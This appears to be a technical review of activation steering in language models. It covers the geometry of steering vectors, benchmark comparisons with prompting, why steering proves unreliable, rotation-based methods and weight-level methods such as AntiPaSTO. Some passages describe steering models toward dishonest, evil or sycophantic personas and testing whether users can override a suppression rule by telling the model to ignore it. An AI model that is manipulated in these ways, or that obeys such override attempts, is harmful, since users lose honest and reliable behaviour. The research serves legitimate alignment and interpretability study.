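Take the activation $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, and add a perpendicular push of length 1, $(-0.8, 0.6)$. The relative strength is $1/5 = 0.2$. The result is $(2.2, 4.6)$, which has length $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.10$ and points $\arctan(0.2) \approx 11.3°$ away from where the activation pointed before. Stronger perpendicular pushes on the same activation give:

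| Length of push | Relative strength | Turn | New length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 11.3° | 5.10 |
| 5 | 1 | 45.0° | 7.07 |
| 10 | 2 | 63.4° | 11.18 |
| 50 | 10 | 84.3° | 50.25 |

Adding a small steering vector mostly turns the activation, while adding a large one mostly lengthens it. Scaling the result back to the activation's original length makes the operation a rotation, as *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) points out. In a real model, most steering vectors are close to perpendicular to most activations, so the table is roughly accurate.

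The last row also shows why the steering strength can't be increased indefinitely. A later layer rescales each activation before processing it. If the added vector is very large, the rescaled activation points almost exactly along the steering vector whatever the text was, so the model loses the information in its input. The model's output becomes less fluent at much lower strengths.

Typical activation lengths vary widely between models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) measured averages of about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. Adding a vector of length 10 therefore has a relative strength of 0.29 in the Llama model and 0.006 in the Qwen model. Lengths also vary within a model. The Qwen model's activations averaged only about 840 while it was writing its answer, so a vector of length 1,000 had nearly twice the relative strength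 there that one would calculate from the average over the prompt.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that researchers conventionally report raw coefficients. Activations tend to get longer as models get bigger, so a coefficient copied from a small model will often be too weak in a large one. This alone could make steering appear to stop working in larger models.

One natural unit for measuring the strength of a push is the difference in means, since adding it once moves an average example without the concept to where the average example with it lies. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered a vision-language model with a fear vector while the model assessed hazards. The vectors had lengths of 33 to 59 and the activations 244 to 391, so one unit was only about a seventh of the activation's length. A relative strength of 1, meaning a push as long as the activation, would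 have been about seven times the difference in means.

### Why behaviour can tip suddenly

As the strength rises, a model's behaviour often hardly changes at first and then changes a lot within a narrow range. Bigelow and colleagues have an explanation that needs nothing abrupt to happen inside the model. If later layers read a concept from the activation in the way a logistic probe does, adding $\alpha v$ raises the log-odds of the concept in proportion to $\alpha$. Examples in the prompt add to the log-odds as well. With $p$ for the probability that the model behaves according to the concept, their formula is

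$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\alpha + \gamma N^{1-\delta}$$

Here $b$ is the model's inclination before steering, $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering strength, and $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt. The constants $\gamma$ and $\delta$ describe how much the examples count, with each new example counting for less than the one before.

Suppose $b = -6$, $a = 2$, and the prompt has no examples. The unsteered model shows the behaviour 0.2% of the time. Steering at strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 raises this to 1.8%, 12%, 50% and 88%. Each step adds 2 to the log-odds, but the first raises the rate by less than 2 percentage points and the third raises it by 38.

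The formula also predicts how steering and prompting combine. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the unsteered model needs 36 examples to reach even odds. Steering at strength 1 reduces this to 16, and strength 2 reduces it to 4. A vector that seems to do nothing in a short test may therefore have brought the model most of the way to a tipping point, and a user's next few messages could move it past that point.

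Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" The personas included psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism, and the prompts held up to 128 examples of answers in character. The fitted formula predicted the model's average behaviour at held-out steering strengths with a correlation of 0.98. Most of those strengths probably lay between ones used for fitting, which makes them easier to predict. The formula also predicted the number of examples at which the model switched to answering in character, with a correlation of 0.97.

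For moral nihilism, the pattern held only for steering coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, a range half as wide as the one for psychopathy. It broke down under very strong steering. Some models, such as Phi-4-mini, showed no clear response to steering.

Such limits arise partly because the vector affects the output in more than one way. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) splits the effect on the model's final scores into a direct part, from the added vector itself as the residual stream carries it to the end, and an indirect part, from the changes it causes in later layers. Only the direct part could grow in a simple way with $\alpha$.

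### The early promise: honesty

Zou and colleagues' honesty experiments did a lot to make steering popular. When asked for a fact about the world, a model named Mount Everest as the highest mountain. When the researchers subtracted the honesty vector, its answer placed the highest mountain in the United States instead of the Himalayas. Adding the vector made the model answer truthfully even when the prompt instructed it to lie.

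On TruthfulQA, a vector computed separately for each question helped the 7-billion-parameter model much more than a fixed one did, as with the 13-billion-parameter model discussed earlier. The smaller model's score rose from 31.0% to 34.1% with the fixed vector and to 47.9% with the per-question vector. Telling the models to be more truthful did not help.

The large gains that made steering look better than prompting in the last result came from the vector that depends on the question. That vector comes from a pair of prompts, so the prompt did help somewhat once the researchers had isolated and amplified its effect. The fixed vector, which is what most people mean by steering, gained between 3 and 7 points.

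### AxBench: steering against prompting

A fairer comparison needs many concepts, free-form answers and a serious attempt at prompting. AxBench, in which Wu and colleagues found that simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders, has all three. It covers 500 concepts, taken from automatically generated descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, with 144 training examples for each. Wu and colleagues tested every method at two layers in each of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

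For each concept, the steered model answers ten ordinary requests at 14 different strengths. Five of the requests serve to choose the best strength and the other five give the score. A judge, which is itself a language model, rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($s_c$), for relevance to the request ($s_r$) and for fluency ($s_f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{1/s_c + 1/s_r + 1/s_f}$$

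which counts as zero if any rating is zero. An answer crammed with the concept but unreadable scores 0, and one rated 2, 1 and 1 scores 1.2. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept.

AxBench also measures detection, as the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it. The averages were:

| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
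| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (learned vector) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting beat every representation method at steering by a wide margin. Fine-tuning the model's parameters scored 0.615 to 0.741, between prompting and ReFT-r1. The difference in means was slightly better than a language model at detecting concepts, but it steered only about a quarter as well as a prompt. The probe was nearly as good at detection but hardly steered at all, which fits the earlier distinction between reading a concept and using it.

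Steering strength explains part of the poor results. With every steering method, answers became less relevant as strength increased. When steering was applied in the earlier layers, increasing the strength made even the concept itself more prominent at first, then less prominent.

AxBench scores for prompting and steering may not carry over to morality, however. Wu and colleagues say that their list of concepts leans towards particular words and misses high-level abstractions. It is easy to prompt a model for more mentions of apple trees and easy for a judge to check for them, but a more moral answer is harder to specify and to judge.

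### How much of the gap have later methods closed?

By 2026 the best steering methods had overtaken prompting on the two Gemma-2 models. They got there mostly by training the vectors.

RePS, from Wu, Yu and colleagues, uses preference training in two directions. Training favours an answer with the concept when the code adds the vector, and an ordinary answer when the code removes the vector's component. Randomly varying the steering strength makes training more stable. On Gemma-2-2B, a RePS vector at layer 10 scored 0.756, against 0.698 for prompting. Prompting scored higher on larger models, with 1.486 against 1.230 on Gemma-3-12B and 1.547 against 1.269 on Gemma-3-27B. As models get larger, their ability to follow prompts seems to improve faster than their response to steering.

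Heyman and Vandeputte had a model write answers under a prompt that asked for a trait, then ran the same answers through the model without that prompt. The difference between the two sets of activations is the prompt's effect at each token. This effect was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same change at every token. They then trained vectors at every layer to imitate the prompt's effect, along with a small probe that sets the strength for each token.

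HyperSteer, a method that Sun and colleagues published in 2025, also edged past prompting. It uses a second network to produce an intervention for each request and steering instruction. For layer 20 of the two Gemma-2 models, the AxBench scores compare as follows:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS, one vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
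| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Imitating a prompt, same push at every token | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Imitating a prompt, strength set per token | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The last two rows suggest that most of the improvement comes from training vectors at every layer, and a smaller part from varying the strength. Heyman and Vandeputte's results for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas also suggest this. They compared methods at the strength where steered text was as coherent as prompted text, and scored how strongly the text expressed the trait from 0 to 100. A difference in means at one layer scored 29 to 35, depending on the model. Prompting scored 72 to 96, and trained vectors at every layer scored 84 to 96, whether or not the strength varied.

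On Gemma-2-2B, however, the higher AxBench score came with noticeably less relevant answers. On formatting instructions, prompting still clearly beat the best steering method on Gemma-2-9B, with 85.7% accuracy against 71.9%, though combining the two reached 93.1%. Training a vector to imitate a prompt also requires a prompt that already works. A morality vector built this way will reflect how the prompt's author and the model interpreted morality.

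Results for sparse autoencoders have also improved. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) argues that AxBench had picked the wrong features. Many features respond to a concept in the input but have little effect on the output, while others affect the output but respond little to the input. Choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the steering score. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, though it uses the best of 20 steering strengths for each feature, and prompting has no equivalent setting to tune.

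All these scores depend on how heavily quality is weighted. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) rescored several methods on 50 AxBench concepts with a minimum rating for fluency and relevance. A minimum of 1.0 out of 2 made almost no difference. Above 1.2, losses grew quickly and were largest for the methods with the strongest steering effects. At 1.7, no concept remained on which every method passed.

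Steering has a clearer advantage over prompting when a user tries to undo it. Wu, Yu and colleagues set up models to avoid certain content, then had users tell them to ignore that rule. On Gemma-3-27B, a rule in the prompt scored 0.275 out of 2 when it came before the user's message and 0.135 when it came after, while the RePS vector scored 0.734. A user can write text that counters a prompt but has no access to the activations. Without an attack, prompting also suppressed content better than steering, scoring 1.258 to 1.031.

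### The same vector can push the wrong way

Average scores hide how unevenly steering works. In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested difference-in-means vectors for dozens of behaviours on Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat. For many inputs, the vector made the intended answer less likely, partly because the models favoured particular answer labels, such as "A" over "B". Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model were mostly hard to steer in the other, so the difficulty seems to depend more on the behaviour, or the dataset meant to capture it, than on the model. The vectors had weaker effects when the prompt included instructions that were absent from their training examples.

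Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in 36 of the same datasets. In one, the model chooses between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week, and the vector is meant to make it more short-sighted. He built each vector for Llama 2-7B-Chat from 250 pairs of examples and tested it on 500 new questions, measuring how far it shifted the model's preference between the two answers. About a third of the answers shifted in the wrong direction. For individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%, and 50% is no better than chance.

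This fits poorly with the log-odds formula. Braun measures the log-odds of one answer against the other, and under the formula a given push should raise them by the same amount for every input. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages, so it is probably best read as describing only averages.

Two properties of the training activations predicted which vectors would be reliable. One is how closely the activation differences from individual pairs of examples agree in direction. Suppose two pairs give the differences $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$. Their average is $(1, 0)$, and each has a cosine of 0.995 with it. If the differences are instead $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$, the average is still $(1, 0)$, but the cosines are only 0.45. The two steering vectors are identical, but the second is poorly aligned with both of the differences it averages. Across the 36 datasets, those with higher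 agreement tended to have larger steering effects and fewer answers shifted the wrong way.

The other property is how well the two sets of activations separate along the steering vector:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each set's projections. If the means are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, then $d'$ is 4 and the sets hardly overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, then $d'$ is 1 and the sets overlap heavily. Adding the vector then still lines up the averages, but it is the wrong correction for many individual examples.

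Braun concludes that some behaviours don't lie along a single straight direction, so no vector can capture them well. His evidence is that changing the training prompts produced very different vectors, with cosines between them as low as 0.07, but mostly the same behaviours stayed easy or hard to steer. He also found that classifiers could fully separate the activations even for behaviours that steered badly. This second finding is weak evidence, because he trained and tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations, and with 4,096 numbers in each activation, a classifier could fit that few perfectly by chance.

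Researchers can check a morality vector before steering with it, because agreement and $d'$ are both computed from activations already recorded to build it. Agreement would probably be lower among examples that mix theft with disloyalty and broken taboos than among examples about theft alone, so a vector meant to represent morality broadly may steer less reliably than one for a narrower part of it.

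## What do rotations and subspaces add to a single straight direction?

Adding a vector treats a concept as one straight line through activation space. Some methods instead use rotations, which turn vectors about the origin while preserving their lengths and the angles between them. Some of these methods rotate the coordinate system so that a concept has its own axis, which leaves the activation unchanged. Others rotate the activation itself towards a concept, which changes what the model computes but keeps the activation the same length.

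### Giving each concept its own axis

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, designed a layer that gives labelled concepts their own axes inside an image-recognition network. In an ordinary network, the activations for unrelated concepts can point in similar directions simply because all activations lie far from zero, or because they form an elongated cloud. The new layer first removes this shared structure, a step called whitening:

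$$z = W(h - \mu), \qquad W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. Each number in $z$ has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and no two numbers are correlated. Rotating $z$ preserves all of this, which leaves the researcher free to choose the axes. The second step learns a rotation $Q$ whose columns $q_j$ line up with the concepts:

$$\max_{Q^\top Q = I}\; \sum_j \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{i \in \text{concept } j} q_j \cdot z_i$$

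Images of aeroplanes should then score highly on the first axis, for example, and images of beds on the second.

Whitening can fix the problem with the four gloomy sentences from earlier, whose wrongness and gloom have a correlation of 0.95. After whitening, a sentence's score on the axis for "wrong" is twice its wrongness minus 1, and gloom has no effect. The cheerful theft at $(1, 0)$ scores 1 and the sad funeral at $(0, 2)$ scores −1, whereas the difference in means had ranked them the other way round. Gloom drops out completely only because wrongness matches the labels exactly in this example. In a real model, gloom would probably still have some effect on the score.

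Steering along the axis, however, adds as much gloom per unit of wrongness as steering along the difference in means. One step along the axis is $(0.5, 0.3)$ in the original coordinates, which is half that difference.

The network has to be trained with the new layer in place, but in four networks that recognise scenes, this changed accuracy by only −0.6 to +0.2 percentage points. In one of them, the average cosine between images of different concepts fell from 0.74 to 0.05. Chen and colleagues also trained an ordinary network to classify the same concepts, and its average cosine stayed at about 0.74. A network can therefore distinguish concepts well without giving them perpendicular directions.

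What an axis represents depends on the layer. In the second layer, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on a blue background. It picked out aeroplanes only in a much later layer. A "wrongness" axis in an early layer of a language model might likewise respond to words such as "steal".

Chen and colleagues also concede that removing all correlations may be too strict, because some concepts, such as aeroplanes and sky, belong together. This would be a serious problem for morality, because care and fairness probably overlap for good reasons, and forcing them onto uncorrelated axes could remove part of what makes both moral. As one remedy, Chen and colleagues suggest giving each group of related concepts its own subspace and making only the subspaces perpendicular to each other.

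### Searching for coordinates the model already uses

Distributed alignment search leaves the network unchanged and looks for a rotation that reveals coordinates it already uses. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, start from a hypothesis in the form of a small program, such as "work out whether the act is wrong, then give a verdict". They run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and rotate both activations. They then copy the coordinates assigned to the concept from the source to the base, rotate back and let the network finish:

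$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(I - P)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + P\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

The orthogonal matrix $R$ performs the rotation, and $P$ keeps the concept's coordinates and sets the rest to zero. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer as though the base input had the source's value of the concept. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce this answer, and gradient descent adjusts $R$ to raise it.

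One of their examples is a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both its inputs are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20°, and the output is "true" if the two hidden numbers add up to more than 1.8. Suppose we want to copy the first input from the source $(1, 1)$ into the base $(0, 1)$, which should change the output from "false" to "true". The hidden numbers are $(-0.34, 0.94)$ for the base and $(0.60, 1.28)$ for the source. Copying only the first hidden number gives $(0.60, 0.94)$, which adds up to 1.54, so the output stays "false".

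The network does represent its first input separately, but the information is spread over both hidden numbers. Turning the hidden layer back by 20° recovers $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. Copying the first number now gives $(1, 1)$, and once the layer is rotated back, the network outputs "true".

Distributed alignment search also worked on trained networks. One small network had to label two pairs of objects as alike if the objects matched within both pairs or within neither. The method found subspaces for whether each pair matched with 100% accuracy, while a search over groups of individual neurons reached only 60%.

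Geiger and colleagues then looked in BERT, an older language model, for a subspace representing whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". They again reached 100%, but the subspace split almost perfectly into two parts, each storing the identity of one word. The model had stored the two words rather than the relation between them. A supposed subspace for wrongness could likewise pass the test while storing only words such as "robbed" and "widow".

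A further experiment, on random networks that performed at chance, shows that the search can also succeed too easily. The search achieved nothing when the hidden layer was small, but accuracy rose when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because the search had far more random structure to exploit.

In the original method, the researcher chooses the size of the subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that also learns the size. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) adds that part of the rotated space should hold whatever has no effect on behaviour, so that not every coordinate needs a meaning.

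For morality, the difficult part is writing the program, because it must predict the right output after every swap, even where moral theories disagree.

### A subspace can work for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warn that swapping activations within a subspace can change the output as predicted even if the model doesn't use that subspace to represent the concept.

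Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first records whether an act is wrong, but no later layer uses it. The second strongly affects the model's verdict but is normally 0, whether or not the act is wrong. A theft lies at $(1, 0)$ and a gift at $(-1, 0)$. Copying either number from the theft to the gift doesn't change the verdict, because later layers don't use the first number and the second is the same in both.

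Now copy the component along the diagonal, $v = (0.71, 0.71)$:

$$h'_{\text{gift}} = h_{\text{gift}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{theft}} - v \cdot h_{\text{gift}})\,v$$

The projections are 0.71 and −0.71, so the swap adds $1.41v$, or $(1, 1)$, and moves the gift to $(0, 1)$. The verdict changes because the second number is now 1, a value it had in neither text. The diagonal carries information about wrongness through the first number and affects the verdict through the second, although nothing in the model connects the two numbers.

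Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in a well-studied task in which a model must track two people's names. Using distributed alignment search, they found a direction in one multilayer perceptron that seemed to encode the position of a name, although earlier work had shown that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. Such layers are prone to the problem because they typically have several times more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. Many patterns of neuron activity therefore cancel out before they reach the stream, so many directions carry information without having any effect.

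They also found a direction in the residual stream for the same position information and confirmed its role with further experiments. They argue that subspaces of the residual stream are less prone to the illusion, so their paper is not a case against subspaces in general.

In January 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues, including several developers of distributed alignment search, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under Makelov's definition, and they attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. The first objection is mostly about what should be called an illusion. It doesn't change the arithmetic, so a successful swap still needs other evidence to show that the model ordinarily uses the subspace.

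The warning applies more to learned steering vectors than to differences in means. A normally inactive number has the same average in both sets of texts, so subtracting one average from the other cancels it. In the example, the difference in means is $(2, 0)$, which wouldn't steer the model, but gradient descent could find the second number directly.

### Concepts that need more than one dimension

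Some concepts don't fit on a line. A line from Monday to Sunday, for example, would put two neighbouring days at opposite ends. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) shows that Mistral 7B places the days of the week at the corners of a heptagon and the months at the corners of a twelve-sided polygon.

A single vector steers badly on such a circle. If the seven days lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at $(1, 0)$ and each day 51.4° further round, then Thursday is at $(-0.90, 0.43)$ and the vector from Monday to Thursday is $(-1.90, 0.43)$. If this vector meant "three days later", adding it to Tuesday would give Friday. Instead it gives $(-1.28, 1.22)$, which is well outside the circle and closest in direction to Thursday. Rotating the plane by 154.3° moves every day forward by three.

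Studies disagree to some extent about what lies between the days. In the 2024 study, phrases such as "very late on Monday" shifted the activation towards the next day, which suggests a continuous circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tested how sensitive the model was to small changes around the ring, and where activations from text fall. It found little evidence that the arcs between days represent meaningful intermediate states, and it favours seven separate spokes. Both the circle and the spokes need a plane, but a smooth curve through a few points doesn't show that a model uses the points in between. This would matter to anyone who arranged the moral foundations on a curve and steered to a position halfway between care and authority.

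*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures how curved activation space is by comparing the distance between two points along the activations with the straight-line distance. On the circle of days, Monday to Thursday is 2.69 along the arc and 1.95 in a straight line, a ratio of 1.38. Raval, Song and colleagues found substantial distortion that varied by concept, and their curved steering paths consistently outperformed straight ones, especially where distortion was strong. However, their straight paths came from PCA, which was among the weakest steering methods in AxBench, so comparison with a trained vector would be a harder test.

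### Turning an activation instead of lengthening it

Angular steering, from *Angular Steering* (2025), rotates activations within one fixed plane. The plane should contain the concept's direction and be perpendicular to the directions of unrelated concepts. With perpendicular axes $b_1$ and $b_2$ of length 1, the part of the activation in the plane is $p = (b_1 \cdot h)\,b_1 + (b_2 \cdot h)\,b_2$, and steering to the angle $\theta$ gives

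$$h' = h - p + \lVert p \rVert\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2)$$

The rotation leaves the part of the activation outside the plane unchanged, including its component along any concept direction perpendicular to the plane. *Selective Steering* (2026) builds on this method and describes $\theta$ as a dial that runs through the full 360°. The whole activation can turn by much less than $\theta$, because most of it usually lies outside any given plane. If an activation has length 5 and the part in the plane has length 1, a quarter turn in the plane turns the whole activation by only 16°.

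Spherical steering uses a different plane for each activation, the one that contains both the activation and the concept direction. If $s$ is the concept direction, $r$ the activation's length, and $v$ the direction of whatever part of the activation is perpendicular to $s$, the steered activation is

$$h' = r\left(\gamma\, s + \sqrt{1 - \gamma^2}\; v\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the cosine with the concept direction that the researcher wants.

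Take the activation $(3, 4)$, of length 5, and the perpendicular direction $(-0.8, 0.6)$ from the earlier example. Adding a vector of length 1 turned the activation by 11.3°. Here are that push and a much stronger one, alongside rotations by the same angles:

| Operation | Result | Length | Component along the concept | Component along the original activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
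| Add length 1 | (2.20, 4.60) | 5.10 | 1 | 5 |
| Turn by 11.3° | (2.16, 4.51) | 5 | 0.98 | 4.90 |
| Add length 10 | (−5, 10) | 11.18 | 10 | 5 |
| Turn by 63.4° | (−2.24, 4.47) | 5 | 4.47 | 2.24 |

At 11.3°, the choice between rotation and addition hardly matters. At 63.4°, the activation has length 5 after a rotation and 11.18 after an addition, but the next layer still receives practically the same input because it rescales the activation before using it. Later layers add their updates to the unrescaled activation in the residual stream, so each update has a smaller relative effect after an addition than after a rotation.

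One argument for rotation is that activation lengths carry little information. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that lengths cluster tightly at a given layer in the four models it covers, so it treats activations as points on a sphere. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) adds some behavioural evidence, as a rotation defended a model against harmful prompts better than a matched additive push did.

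Rotation is also well suited to steering only when necessary. *Steering Geometry* (2026) applies spherical steering to the basic human values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. For each value, the method compares the activation with the value's direction and its opposite, and rotates the activation only if it is sufficiently closer to the opposite. This leaves a response that already expresses the value unchanged, whereas plain addition would push it further.

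A reflection, like a rotation, preserves an activation's length. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a reflection that reverses an activation's component along a concept. It also derives edits that replace one concept with another while changing everything else as little as possible.

### Angle carries the concept, but length still matters

Georgii Aparin and Tatiana Gaintseva tested the assumptions behind rotation in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They used seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets covering truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment.

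They first trained probes on whole activations, on activations scaled to length 1, and on the lengths alone. For toxicity in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were right 84.0%, 83.9% and 53.1% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. The other models and datasets showed the same pattern. So for these concepts, nearly all the information a linear probe can extract is in the activation's direction.

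The lengths are less uniform than they would be on a sphere. Across ten kinds of text, the standard deviation of the length at the steered layer was 4% to 15% of the average length in the Llama and Qwen models, and 17% to 88% in Gemma-2-9B.

Aparin and Gaintseva then used spherical steering to set each activation's cosine with the concept direction. They measured the average improvement on the target task, in percentage points, and how much steering raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia passages. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a ratio of 1 means no damage. They repeated the test with each rotated activation stretched to 1.2 times its original length. The turns below assume that the activation started out perpendicular to the concept:

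| Target cosine | Turn | Improvement on task | Perplexity ratio, length kept | Perplexity ratio, length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 1.6 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 17.5° | 6.0 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 30.0° | 6.7 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 44.4° | 3.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

Almost all the benefit came from the first 17.5° of rotation. Rotating to 30° added less than a percentage point and made perplexity nearly five times worse, and at 44.4° some of the benefit disappeared. Large rotations can therefore damage the model even when they preserve an activation's length. The 70-billion-parameter model was even more fragile, with a perplexity ratio of 19.2 at a cosine of 0.5.

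Stretching the activation helped most at the strongest setting, where it reduced the increase in perplexity from 152-fold to 84-fold and barely changed the task results. Aparin and Gaintseva therefore recommend treating angle and length as separate settings. But the model is hardly more usable after an 84-fold increase than after a 152-fold one, and stretching made almost no difference at a cosine of 0.3, where steering worked well.

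They suggest that when an activation's length is fixed, strong steering leaves too little room for other information. This explanation seems incomplete, because stretching the whole activation doesn't change the concept's share of it. Stretching may instead help by making the later layers' updates smaller relative to the activation, when those layers are responding to a badly distorted input.

Stretching also explains why addition did better than rotation at high strengths. Adding enough of a perpendicular vector to reach a cosine of 0.7 with it makes the activation 1.4 times as long, and in the experiments this usually gave lower perplexity than rotating to the same angle without changing the length. The gap was small at low strengths. For a morality vector at moderate strength, choosing between adding and rotating probably matters much less than choosing the direction.

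### Rotating what a layer responds to

AntiPaSTO, a method by the independent researcher Michael Clark, rotates part of the model's weights. Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a list of input patterns, each with a strength and an output pattern. The layer measures how much of each input pattern is present, multiplies by the strength and writes the matching output pattern. AntiPaSTO keeps the output patterns fixed, rotates the input patterns and adjusts the strengths:

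$$W'(\alpha) = U\,(S + \alpha\,\Delta S)\,R(\alpha)\,V^\top + W_{\text{res}}$$

The columns of $U$ and $V$ hold the output and input patterns, $S$ holds the strengths, and $W_{\text{res}}$ is the part of the matrix that the method doesn't change. Training sets the adjustment $\Delta S$ and the rotation $R$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 or −1 steers in opposite directions, and 0 restores the original model. Clark applies the method to the matrices that write into the residual stream. A steering vector makes the same change to every activation, whereas this method's change depends on the activation, because the layer now responds to slightly different patterns.

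Training uses 800 pairs of short prompts that differ only in whether they tell the model it is honest or dishonest, and it doesn't require anyone to write or rate answers. It rewards opposite shifts along the direction that separates honest from dishonest, and penalises the adapter if the next-token probabilities move too far or in the wrong order.

Clark tested the result on DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas in which honesty often competes with values such as loyalty or self-interest. None of them appeared in training. He also wrote 40 control questions about arithmetic and arbitrary preferences, such as a favourite colour, which honesty shouldn't affect. His score, which runs from 0 to 100, rewards intended changes of answer and subtracts for changes in the wrong direction and on the control questions. For Gemma-3-1B, the results were:

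| Method | Intended changes | Wrong-way changes | Control answers changed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiPaSTO | 29.9% | 1.9% | 47.0% | 31.2 |
| Simple prompt | 10.0% | 1.3% | 13.4% | 4.5 |
| Added vector | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

A more carefully written prompt scored 13.0. AntiPaSTO evidently transferred to unfamiliar dilemmas, and did so much better than an added vector. This transfer depended on the rotation. In a separate set of runs, the full method scored 21.4, while a version that adjusted only the strengths scored 0.2, although Clark ran that version only twice.

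Steering for honesty also changed nearly half of the answers to the control questions, a larger share than it changed on the honesty questions. Similarly, in OLMo-3-7B-Think, going from $\alpha = -1$ to $\alpha = 1$ moved the log-odds by 0.8 on honesty questions, but by 1.0 on arithmetic and 1.6 on arbitrary preferences. This looks more like a broad change in how the model answers questions than a change in honesty.

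The size of AntiPaSTO's lead over the simple prompt also depends on the scoring. Clark gives more weight to answers the model originally gave with high confidence. Applying his formula to the unweighted percentages in the table gives roughly 32 for AntiPaSTO and 14 for the simple prompt, a lead of about twofold instead of sevenfold.

Clark also trained separate versions for five other values. AntiPaSTO beat the careful prompt on four of them (ambition, friendliness, responsibility and tradition) and lost on courage. Average scores ranged from 7.3 to 14.4, but results varied a lot between runs. For friendliness, the average was 12.8, with a standard deviation of 15.1.

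AntiPaSTO's results on larger models were erratic. With the default settings, it scored 5.5 on Gemma-3-4B. After some searching for better settings, it reached 43.9 on Gemma-3-12B, against 17.2 for the simple prompt, but 68% of the model's control answers changed. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best version of AntiPaSTO scored 9.4 and the simple prompt scored 19.9.

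## Can a concept be placed or amplified during training?

Most of the steering described so far happens while the model runs, so the researcher's code has to change the activations at every token. Changing the weights makes the effect last. A researcher can train a model to produce the steered activations by itself, or steer its activations only during training, which changes the weights it learns. A researcher can also assign a concept a fixed direction before training begins, or write a direction into the weights of a trained model.

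Training a model to imitate the effect of a morality vector should make it more moral, in whatever sense the vector captures, but adding the same vector during ordinary fine-tuning may well make the model less moral afterwards.

### Training the weights to imitate a steering vector

Zou and colleagues got their best results on TruthfulQA by computing a new vector for every question, but this was slow. Their method LoRRA (low-rank representation adaptation) moves that computation into training.

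The part that learns is an adapter, which is a small addition to a weight matrix:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The original matrix $W$ stays fixed. $B$ is tall and narrow, and $A$ is short and wide, so together they hold far fewer numbers than $W$. A $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter (8 columns in $B$ and 8 rows in $A$) holds 65,536. Zou and colleagues attach adapters only to the attention weights.

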